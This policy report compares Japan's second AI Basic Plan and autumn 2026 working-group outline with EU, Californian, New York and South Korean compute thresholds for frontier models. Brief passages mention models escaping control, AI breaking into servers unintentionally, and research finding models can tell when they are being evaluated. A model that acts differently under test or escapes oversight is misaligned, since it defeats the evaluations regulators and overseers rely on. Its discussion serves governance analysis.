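| First Basic Plan, December 2025 | No separate term in the passages on risk and AISI | Evaluating AI models in general |
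| Cabinet Office discussion paper, April 2026 | "frontier AI" (フロンティアAI) | Testing by AISI |
| White Paper 2.0, May 2026 | "particularly powerful models that could pose threats to society" | International talks on audits and containment |
| Draft of the second plan, June 2026 | "high-performance AI" | Cyber defence, evaluation and review of the law |
| Second plan, July 2026 | "highly capable frontier AI" | The same as in June |

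None of these documents defines the models it describes. Officials gave no amount of training compute, test score or list of examples, and did not specify which other systems a model must outperform.

The change in wording between June and July looks like a translator's choice, because the Cabinet Office's Japanese draft from July, *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), still used 高性能AI ("high-performance AI"). Where that draft refers to high-performance AI chips, the English plan has "highly capable frontier AI semiconductors", as if someone had replaced the phrase throughout without checking each case. The English plan also translates the same Japanese term in two ways within one sentence about international risks, first as "advanced AI" and then as "highly capable frontier AI".

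The plan's Japanese wording does not support the conclusion that Japan had adopted the American legal category of a frontier model or linked the plan to the "advanced AI systems" of the Hiroshima Process, though someone who reads only the English might conclude either. The Cabinet Office marks the translation as provisional and refers readers to the original.

The phrase "highly capable frontier AI" appears 11 times in the English plan. Six mentions are about defenders using such AI, for example to check government systems for flaws. Four are about its risks, evaluation or governance, and one is about chips. Officials therefore wanted access to these models at least as much as control over them, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the foreign companies that make the models. They also wanted to avoid depending too heavily on any one country or company.

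### Reviewing the AI Promotion Act

The July plan commits the government to "proactively and continuously review systems and related measures, including the AI Act". The cabinet says this is because technical progress, such as the arrival of highly capable AI, is making risks more complex and serious. It also promises to use Article 16 inquiries in "a more agile manner". The June draft has the same sentences but uses a different term for the models.

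The Act already had a review clause, so the cabinet needed no new authority. The plan links the review to a particular kind of AI but sets no timetable and proposes no change to the law. The review could have led to better guidelines or to binding duties. The cabinet plans to revise the Basic Plan every year in principle, and wants the AI Strategic Headquarters to collect information on incidents, technology and foreign rules so that ministries can check whether their rules still work.

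The cabinet did not take up the party's request to consider penalties for ignoring Article 16 inquiries, or its idea of having operators of important AI produce safety reports. The only penalties in the plan come from an amendment to the personal information law. The amendment lets companies share personal data without people's consent if the recipients use it only for AI development and other work that counts as compiling statistics. Those who break these conditions can face financial penalties.

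The plan mentions CBRNE terrorism, fraud and cyberattacks as matters for the police and other ministries. Unlike the Hiroshima code, it does not call for developers to test whether their models could help someone make CBRNE weapons.

### What AISI would do

The cabinet went further on testing. It wants AISI to evaluate highly capable AI "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security". AISI would also collect information on how well AI models perform in cybersecurity and test the models itself. It would work on ways to trace what AI has done, technical safeguards, and information sharing in a crisis.

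The government promised to recruit more technical experts and to connect AISI's findings to laws, guidelines and ministries' work. The second plan repeats the aim of "fundamentally" strengthening AISI but omits the first plan's promise to double AISI's staff and its comparison with Britain. Without a staffing target, it is hard to check whether the government has kept its word.

AISI can test a model that anyone can use, as long as the developer's terms allow it. Testing a model before release, or one as closely held as Mythos, requires the developer's help, and the plan does not give AISI the power to demand it. The ruling party had wanted higher salaries for AISI's experts and more staff on loan from ministries, but raising pay or adding staff would not by itself give AISI access to these models.

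### Business and the regulatory reform council

The Japan Association of New Economy responded to the June draft within four days. In *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), the association again objected to the short comment period, this time less than a week. It accepted that the government should keep the AI Promotion Act under review, but wanted officials to consult industry widely and rely mainly on self-regulation based on guidelines.

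The association also asked for companies that follow the guidelines to face lower liability when their AI causes harm, arguing that they would otherwise have no incentive to follow soft law. This would reward careful companies, but the Article 13 guidelines deliberately set no single standard, so a court would struggle to decide who had complied. People harmed by a compliant company's AI might also have to bear the loss themselves.

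On cybersecurity, the association cited Mythos and pointed out a risk in the government's defence plans. When an AI model scans a system for flaws, both the system's source code and the model are sensitive. The association wanted the government to require protected computing environments that hide both, even from the people who run the computers. It also questioned the draft's terms for agentic and trustworthy AI. It quoted the passages on high-performance AI without asking for a definition, even though the term could one day determine which of its members face legal duties.

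The BSA (2026), an association of software companies including AI developers, sent its recommendations on 10 July, four days before the cabinet's decision. It welcomed the government's aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

Seven members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, which advises the government on changing its rules, wanted both more freedom to experiment and firmer enforcement. In *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (2026), dated 29 June, Ochiai, Nakamuro, Ashizawa and colleagues complained that establishing whether a new AI service is lawful in Japan can take years, while large foreign companies launch services through their chatbots without settling the question. They also described a deadlock in which companies need trials to show that a product is safe, but ministries will not allow trials until the companies have shown that it is. They cited Anthropic's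 Fable 5, which the company launched and suspended within days, as an example of how fast AI moves.

The members argued that regulatory reform should include new or stricter rules where the risks justify them. They said ministries should specify the level of safety a product must reach and let companies choose how to reach it. This would work only with good enforcement, which they thought was weaker in Japan than in other countries for AI and digital services. They called for stronger sanctions and enforcement so that all companies compete on equal terms.

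SoftBank, by contrast, had seen penalties as a threat to equal treatment. Penalties can even out competition only if officials can enforce them abroad. The council members were arguing for fair competition across digital services, not for special duties on models with dangerous abilities.

Under the July plan, the council will take part in a wider review of AI rules, alongside the AI Strategic Headquarters and a new coordinating team in the Cabinet Secretariat. The plan contains no new sanctions for AI companies.

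### The reported "high-impact" category

Tech Jacks Solutions gave some readers abroad a different account of Japan's policy. Its article *Japan Basic AI Plan Approved* reported that the Cabinet Office had approved the Basic Plan on 14 April 2026, that the plan applied to developers of "high-impact" frontier AI models, and that an "Expert Investigation Team" would define that category in the third quarter of the year. The site repeated the date in another article and advised companies to treat the third quarter as their next critical decision point.

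The official documents do not support this. The cabinet had adopted the first plan in December, and in April the Cabinet Office was discussing how to revise it. The government's one-page *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) dates the second cabinet decision to 14 July. The second plan contains no category of "high-impact" models, no reporting duty for their developers and no deadline for a definition. The passages on AI rules and governance that the Cabinet Office reprinted from the first plan also contain none of these.

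The "Expert Investigation Team" is probably the expert panel under Yutaka Matsuo. Tech Jacks Solutions also said the plan created a council for promoting AI strategy, but the AI Strategic Headquarters had set up that council in September 2025.

The April discussion paper contains some similar language. It names AI whose misuse or malfunction would have a large impact as a subject for AISI's research and advice. It also records a working group member's view that the government should take a common approach, across all fields, to companies whose size or influence gives them special responsibilities as part of society's infrastructure. Neither passage creates a legal category. By the end of the third quarter, Japan had no official definition of high-performance AI, and the 2026 working group had not yet met.

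## Model thresholds in the EU, US states and South Korea

Papers for the 2026 working group's first meeting, on 28 October, compared how other governments decide which models to regulate. According to the comparison, as reported by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and other US states define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training compute reaches 10²⁶ FLOP.

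The EU's threshold is lower than the American one, so it covers more models. The EU's threshold only creates a presumption, whereas California's defines which models are covered, so officials there cannot add a smaller one. South Korea uses the American figure as the first of three conditions.

### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and is suitable for building into a variety of other companies' systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The Act uses "provider" for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, but Japan's guidelines would normally call that company a "developer".

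The definition doesn't specify how many tasks are enough, so the European Commission, which enforces the rules on models, published guidelines on 18 July 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model must have been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and be able to generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text, to meet the Commission's test. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission's draft had suggested 10²² FLOP. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

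The compute figure is low. A model with one billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, exceeds it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission therefore treats the test as indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to be general-purpose, regardless of its training compute. The list of outputs also excludes scientific models that produce no language, images or video, such as one that only designs proteins.

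The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. A developer of any general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators who ask
- give companies that build on the model the information they need about its abilities and limits
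- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Japan's guidelines also ask developers to pass information to the companies that build on their models, but in the EU a regulator can fine a developer that refuses.

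### Systemic risk: a presumption and a power to designate

The EU's higher level covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model is an exception because its particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply.

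The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's parameter count, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach in the EU market. The Act presumes a large reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission may also change the 10²⁵ figure, or add benchmarks to it, without a new law.

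The developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, to show that they comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

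### Who is responsible for a modified model in the EU

A Tokyo company that fine-tunes an American model is a developer under Japan's guidelines, however little training it does. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it would probably not count as the provider of a new general-purpose model, because that requires a significant change to the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

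Developers often keep the original model's training compute secret. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, companies that cannot know or estimate it instead use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The European Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Companies whose modifications reach it have limited duties, mainly to document the changes, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

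The rule spares thousands of companies from writing documentation for models they did not build. But compute is an especially poor guide to risk here, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little training. A company could make a model much more dangerous this way while using far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission would then have to rely on the broader test of significant change and apply it case by case.

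### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The act, whose full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

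Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory can therefore count as large if it belongs to a wealthy group. SB Intuitions would pass the revenue test because it belongs to SoftBank, but to qualify it would still have to train, or start training, a model above 10²⁶ operations.

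Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, on matters such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report dangers.

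Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

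Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework covers outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the company's own use of its models. Developers must summarise their risk assessments for each new model. They must also send summaries about internal use to the state, normally every three months, even for models that have no customers.

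Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework, which defines the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk and the precautions the developer will take. The developer breaks the law if it fails to follow that framework. The law sets no required level of safety, so a developer may comply better by following a lax framework than by breaking a demanding one.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A small company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it fails to do so.

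### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first approved a tougher and more complicated bill in June 2025. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models trained on a frontier model's output if their own compute cost more than $5 million, and it banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

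On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that replaced these provisions with California's definitions and most of its duties. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than California's law in several ways. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contacts. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's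 costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue.

This is registration, not licensing, because filing does not depend on a model passing a safety test. A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the system and can add reporting requirements. ZDNet Korea reported in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026) that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that registration has already begun. The article also says that Australia is preparing legislation to require risk assessments and incident reports.

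### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and also applies to companies abroad, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Much of the Act concerns "high-impact AI", a category based on sensitive uses such as healthcare. Article 32 sets a separate safety duty for AI that DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* calls "high-performance AI". Translators have used the same English term for Japan's undefined category, but the Korean category has a legal definition.

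The decree under the Act sets three conditions, and an AI system must meet all of them:

1. Its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The government chose the 10²⁶ threshold partly because of American practice. The second and third conditions are not numerical. They can exempt a large but ordinary model from the duty as the technology advances, but they cannot extend the duty to a dangerous model below 10²⁶. The definition is therefore narrower than the American one, and companies have more grounds to dispute whether it covers their models.

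A covered company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), according to VentureSquare's *The Basic AI Act*. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. A fine of this size is unlikely to persuade a large foreign developer, so compliance would depend mostly on the order and the publicity around it.

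In August 2026, the ministry was still consulting on a notice about how to carry out Article 32. An earlier draft, described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, gave companies seven days to report a serious incident. The August draft required a first report within 24 hours of learning of the incident. Companies would then have to describe their initial response within seven days of that report, and the cause, damage and plans to prevent a repeat within 15 days.

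In comments on that draft, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to wait, arguing that companies might build procedures for rules that a ministry study group would soon replace. The group, set up in March, was expected to consider whether compute was still the right test, whether the duty should apply to models or systems, and who should bear it. BSA also complained that the draft did not define the "substantial" modification that would make a second company responsible.

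안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend South Korea's AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August. The bill closest to Japan's debate, from Kim Seong-won and nine other lawmakers, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors consider the existing law too general to deal with cyber threats from powerful new models. Another bill would require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Others concern government use of AI, labels on AI-made content, training data, workers and children.

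The bills were at an early stage in August. The amendments that took effect on 21 July covered other matters, such as having public bodies consider AI products first when buying, as the newspaper Edaily reported in *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

### The rules side by side

| | EU, general-purpose | EU, systemic risk | California | New York | South Korea, Article 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
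| Compute | Above 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | At least 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Other tests | Generates language, or images or video from text | Developer can contest; Commission can designate smaller models | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Same revenue test; model developed, deployed or operating in New York | Most advanced technology and a broad, serious risk |
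| Main duties | Documentation, information for downstream companies, copyright policy, training-data summary | Also testing, risk reduction and security | Release report; large developers also publish and follow a risk framework | As in California, plus registration for large developers | Manage risks throughout the AI's life and report the results |
| Incident reports | None | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 24 hours for the first report (August 2026 draft) |
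| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Same | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won |
| In force | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Same | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 |

### Three models under every regime

Suppose three companies each train a language model and offer it in the EU, South Korea and these US states. The usual formula for training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

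| Model | Training compute | EU | California and New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | General-purpose; no presumption of systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| B: 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| C: 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Meets the compute condition; depends on the other two |

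The regimes differ most on Model B. In the EU, its developer has to test it for systemic risks, protect it and report serious incidents, while the two American laws and Article 32 do not apply. Model A has 63% of the compute needed for the EU's presumption, but the Commission could still designate it, for instance if it did unusually well on tests of dangerous abilities.

A model's design can change which thresholds it meets. If Model C were a mixture-of-experts model that used only 100 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, its compute would fall to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold but far below the other two. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, and the original Model C is close enough to the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that an error of that size could put its estimate on either side.

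The regimes also differ on models that one company trains and another fine-tunes. The Tokyo chatbot company might fine-tune Model A on a billion tokens of customer conversations, which would take about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. To meet the EU's one-third test, it would have to use 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much.

Suppose one company trains a model with 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another buys it and adds 3 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶. In the EU, the first company already has the systemic-risk duties, and the second has added too little compute to become a provider under the one-third test. Under South Korea's draft, the second company could take on every duty if its change counted as substantial and the model met the other conditions, although it supplied only 3% of the compute. BSA objected to this because the second company may know nothing about the original training data or test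 results. In California and New York, probably neither company is a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the compute each has used, and neither has used 10²⁶ FLOP alone.

### How well compute predicts capability

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are useful for judging any threshold. Compute thresholds do well on the first two, but are harder for outsiders to verify because many developers do not publish the size of their models or datasets.

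Among models built with similar methods at about the same time, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide which precautions a model needs.

Training compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability as methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At eight months, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. A developer could then match a model at California's threshold using only as much compute as the EU's threshold. Efficiency may improve more slowly for small models.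 *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the historical gain depended on training at large scale.

Model A already has a real counterpart. According to its technical report, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version further trained in reasoning that rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Even with that extra training, a model close to the best of its time was probably below every compute threshold except the EU's lowest.

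Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning by R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while the same starting model reached only 47% after large-scale reinforcement learning. The distilled model benefited from R1's training, but its own compute total doesn't include that training. The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which is much less than the computation used to train the model that generated it. New York's original bill included a provision on cheaper copies of frontier models that was meant to close this gap, but the amendment removed it.

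A model can also perform better when it uses more computation on each answer. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, then made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from 50% to 57% without further training. The gain was modest, but it would not have changed the model's classification under any threshold in the table. An attacker who can afford to run a model for days, or to run many copies, may get much better performance from it than its developer's first tests suggested.

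A fixed threshold can also cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Many of them would no longer be among the most capable. A regulator could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, but an efficient and dangerous model would then be more likely to fall below it.

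The evidence rules out compute as a measure of danger. It is a weaker objection to using compute to identify the companies regulators should talk to first, because frontier developers have mostly used their efficiency gains to build better models with large amounts of compute. Missing an occasional model matters less for this purpose if the regulator has another way to reach it, as the Commission does.

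### The alternatives and their faults

A law could keep a compute threshold but let it rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning examined a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and expected it to capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But whether a developer's model is covered would then depend on what its rivals train. A company might begin training a covered model and find, after a competitor's announcement, that the law no longer applies to it, even though the model would be just as useful to an attacker as before.

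*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead, with triggers based on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research and development. These triggers suit risks that come from a company's conduct, including its security and internal use of models, and they don't require measuring training compute. They could miss a small laboratory that finds an efficient method or distils someone else's model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group whose principles SB 53 endorses, expressed scepticism about thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics. It described compute as the most attractive measure of cost, but one that works best in combination with other measures. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, though revenue indicates how much regulation a company can pay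 for and has little to do with what its model can do.

Outsiders can check a capability threshold more easily than a compute threshold, because they can test a released model themselves, but a capability threshold gives less early notice and is less simple. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A reassuring result is harder to trust if the model can recognise the test, although this does not prove that the model will behave differently. A developer that wants to avoid regulation also has a reason to put less effort into finding its model's best performance.

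Kim Seong-won's bill would bring designation to South Korea. Designation lets officials weigh all this evidence together, but they have to defend each decision against a company that knows far more about its own model than they do.

A law can also use compute and capability for different purposes. California and New York use compute to decide which developers to cover, then require the large ones to test for dangerous capabilities against thresholds the developers set themselves. A country that wanted to set the capability threshold itself could still use compute to decide which models to test, but it would have to choose how many to include. A cut-off of 10²⁶ FLOP would have excluded DeepSeek's model. Lowering it to 10²⁴ would have included that model, along with a great many harmless ones that someone would have to pay to test.

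## Autumn 2026: which AI services a binding Japanese law would cover

The 2026 working group had the compute thresholds of the EU and the US states available at its first meeting, on 28 October. The government had not decided on a threshold of its own when it presented the outline of a bill thirty days later. The group had started with a few kinds of harm it wanted to prevent, then identified the services that could cause them.

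### The group and its timetable

The Cabinet Office set up the group because it feared that misuse or unexpected behavior of high-performance AI could endanger lives. Joji Shishido chairs it. Three of the other six members, Naoto Ikegai, Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, helped write the ruling party's February 2024 outline, which proposed that the state designate the developers of large foundation models.

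The remaining members are Miho Naganuma of NEC, who leads an international strategy group at the business federation Keidanren; Yosuke Okada, the head of ABEJA; and Naoaki Okazaki, a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo who works on language models.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 October | Members discussed the limits of current law and how other governments choose which models to regulate |
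| 11 November | Six AI companies gave their views, and the secretariat presented a first draft of what the law should contain |
| 18 November | The group considered a fuller outline by circulating the papers, without gathering in a room |
| 27 November | The government presented the outline of the bill |

Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the first meeting that arguing over whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. On 9 November, before the group met again, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that Japan would review the AI Promotion Act and related rules.

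The group worked faster than the 2024 study group, which took almost five months to get from its first meeting to a draft report. The government wanted to publish its overall plan by the end of the year, according to a Kyodo News report cited by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) in *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026).

### Which risks need a law

On 11 November, the secretariat divided AI into systems above a certain level of performance and all others, and risks into "specified" risks and the rest, creating a grid of four boxes.

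| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a certain level of performance | Strong need for hard law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

A leading chatbot that helps someone break into a hospital's network would belong in the top left box. If the same chatbot wrote a defamatory article, the victim would still rely on existing defamation law.

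The outline of 18 November names three specified risks: the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, its misuse for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons, and unexpected behaviour by the AI itself, where any of these could seriously disrupt society. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the group chose them because they had become especially prominent since the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act. The group thought a single law for every AI risk would be inappropriate. At the first meeting, members had warned against using AI law for everything when privacy law and industry statutes could deal with much of it.

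According to Kyodo's report on the finished outline, which IT Home relayed in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), providers would have to prevent their AI from, for example, explaining how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or breaking into another company's servers when nobody intended it to.

The grid resembles the government's matrix of May 2024, which sorted AI by a company's role and the level of risk. The new version separates an AI's power from the kind of harm people fear, so being powerful does not by itself subject a model to new duties on copyright or discrimination. It also reverses a choice in the interim report of February 2025 by making cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, which that report had left to the ministries concerned, the main reason for a law.

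The box at the bottom left is the hardest to defend. It could include a small model that is poor at most tasks but very good at designing toxins. Existing law can punish a person who makes or uses a poison, but mostly after the event, and it does not require anyone to test the model. If "performance" means general ability, the new duties would not apply to this model. If it means the ability to cause the specified harms, the model would move up a row and the problem would mostly disappear. The outline of 18 November is closer to the second meaning.

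### How capable an AI must be

Under that outline, the law would apply only to providers of AI that could play a central role in causing serious harm. A chatbot that corrects the grammar of a fraudulent email helps the fraudster, but the fraudster could manage without it. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and writes a program to exploit it plays a central role under any interpretation. Many cases will fall in between, such as a model that cuts a skilled attacker's work from a month to a week, or one that guides a novice through published chemistry steps they could not have followed alone.

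In such cases, testers often ask how much more a person can do with the model than with what they would otherwise use. A strong model may add a great deal compared with a search engine, but a new service may add very little compared with the best model anyone can already download, even though it could do just as much damage. A rule based on comparison with downloadable models would gradually stop covering services as those models caught up. A rule based on a fixed level of ability would keep covering them and would take in more companies every year. The group has not chosen between these rules.

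The member who had asked to use measured capability alongside training compute did not rule out compute as a first filter, but the November outline describes its test in terms of capability.

Capability is also a weaker guide to unexpected behaviour than to misuse. Tests of hacking skill can indicate how much damage a model could do if it behaved unexpectedly, but not how likely that is. The likelihood depends partly on how its developer trained it and partly on what people connect it to. An ordinary model with an administrator's password may be able to do more harm by accident than a more capable one that can only reply to questions.

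### How much use in Japan

The group reasoned that a Japanese law should cover only services that could cause serious harm in Japan, and that a company should be able to tell when it has a legal duty. It therefore thought it reasonable to consider how much people in Japan use a service. A foreign service with a certain level of use should "naturally" be covered, according to the outline. Kyodo describes the test as a certain number of users in Japan.

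This responds to members' worry about unclear coverage and to another complaint from the first meeting, that Japanese companies would bear the burden alone if the government could not enforce the law abroad. Including foreign services only partly addresses that complaint, because the government still has to enforce the law against foreign companies.

Use in Japan is an imperfect measure of the danger a service poses to the country. An attacker overseas could damage a Japanese power company with a service that nobody in Japan uses. The law would not cover that service, even though this is the harm that worries the group. The gap is defensible, because a company with no Japanese customers has little reason to study Japanese law, and Japan has few means of making it comply.

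Leaving a model out of the law is harder to justify when its developer has released it to only a few organisations because it is dangerous, as with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the government counts each model's users, a developer could stay below the threshold by restricting access. That restriction may be a sensible precaution, but a thief who stole the weights, or an employee who misused an account, could still use the model for purposes other than those organisations' own.

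The government would also have to decide whether to count accounts, people, requests or revenue, each of which would favour a different kind of company. A developer that sells access to other companies may know that it has 200 business customers in Japan but not how many people use those customers' products. The EU presumes that a model with 10,000 registered business users has a large reach, and a company can at least check that number against its customer list.

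A new service has no users on the day it opens, when safety testing would be most useful. If the duties attach to the company, an established provider would have to meet them for each new model from the start. If they attach to each service, the law might not cover a new product for its first weeks, however capable it was.

### Specialised services

The group suggested considering an exemption for services whose specifications keep the risk low, for example because they are built for one particular use. Being specialised should not be enough to qualify, because a narrow purpose can itself be risky, as with a tool that predicts how poisonous a new molecule will be.

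The exemption would apply to services rather than models, so a general chatbot might be covered while a timetable assistant built on the same model is exempt. That makes sense if the assistant cannot do anything else. But if its only limit is a written instruction to discuss trains, a persistent user may be able to get around the instruction and use the model for other things. A useful exemption would therefore depend on whether the limits hold up in testing, not on how the company describes its product.

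### Companies that build on someone else's model

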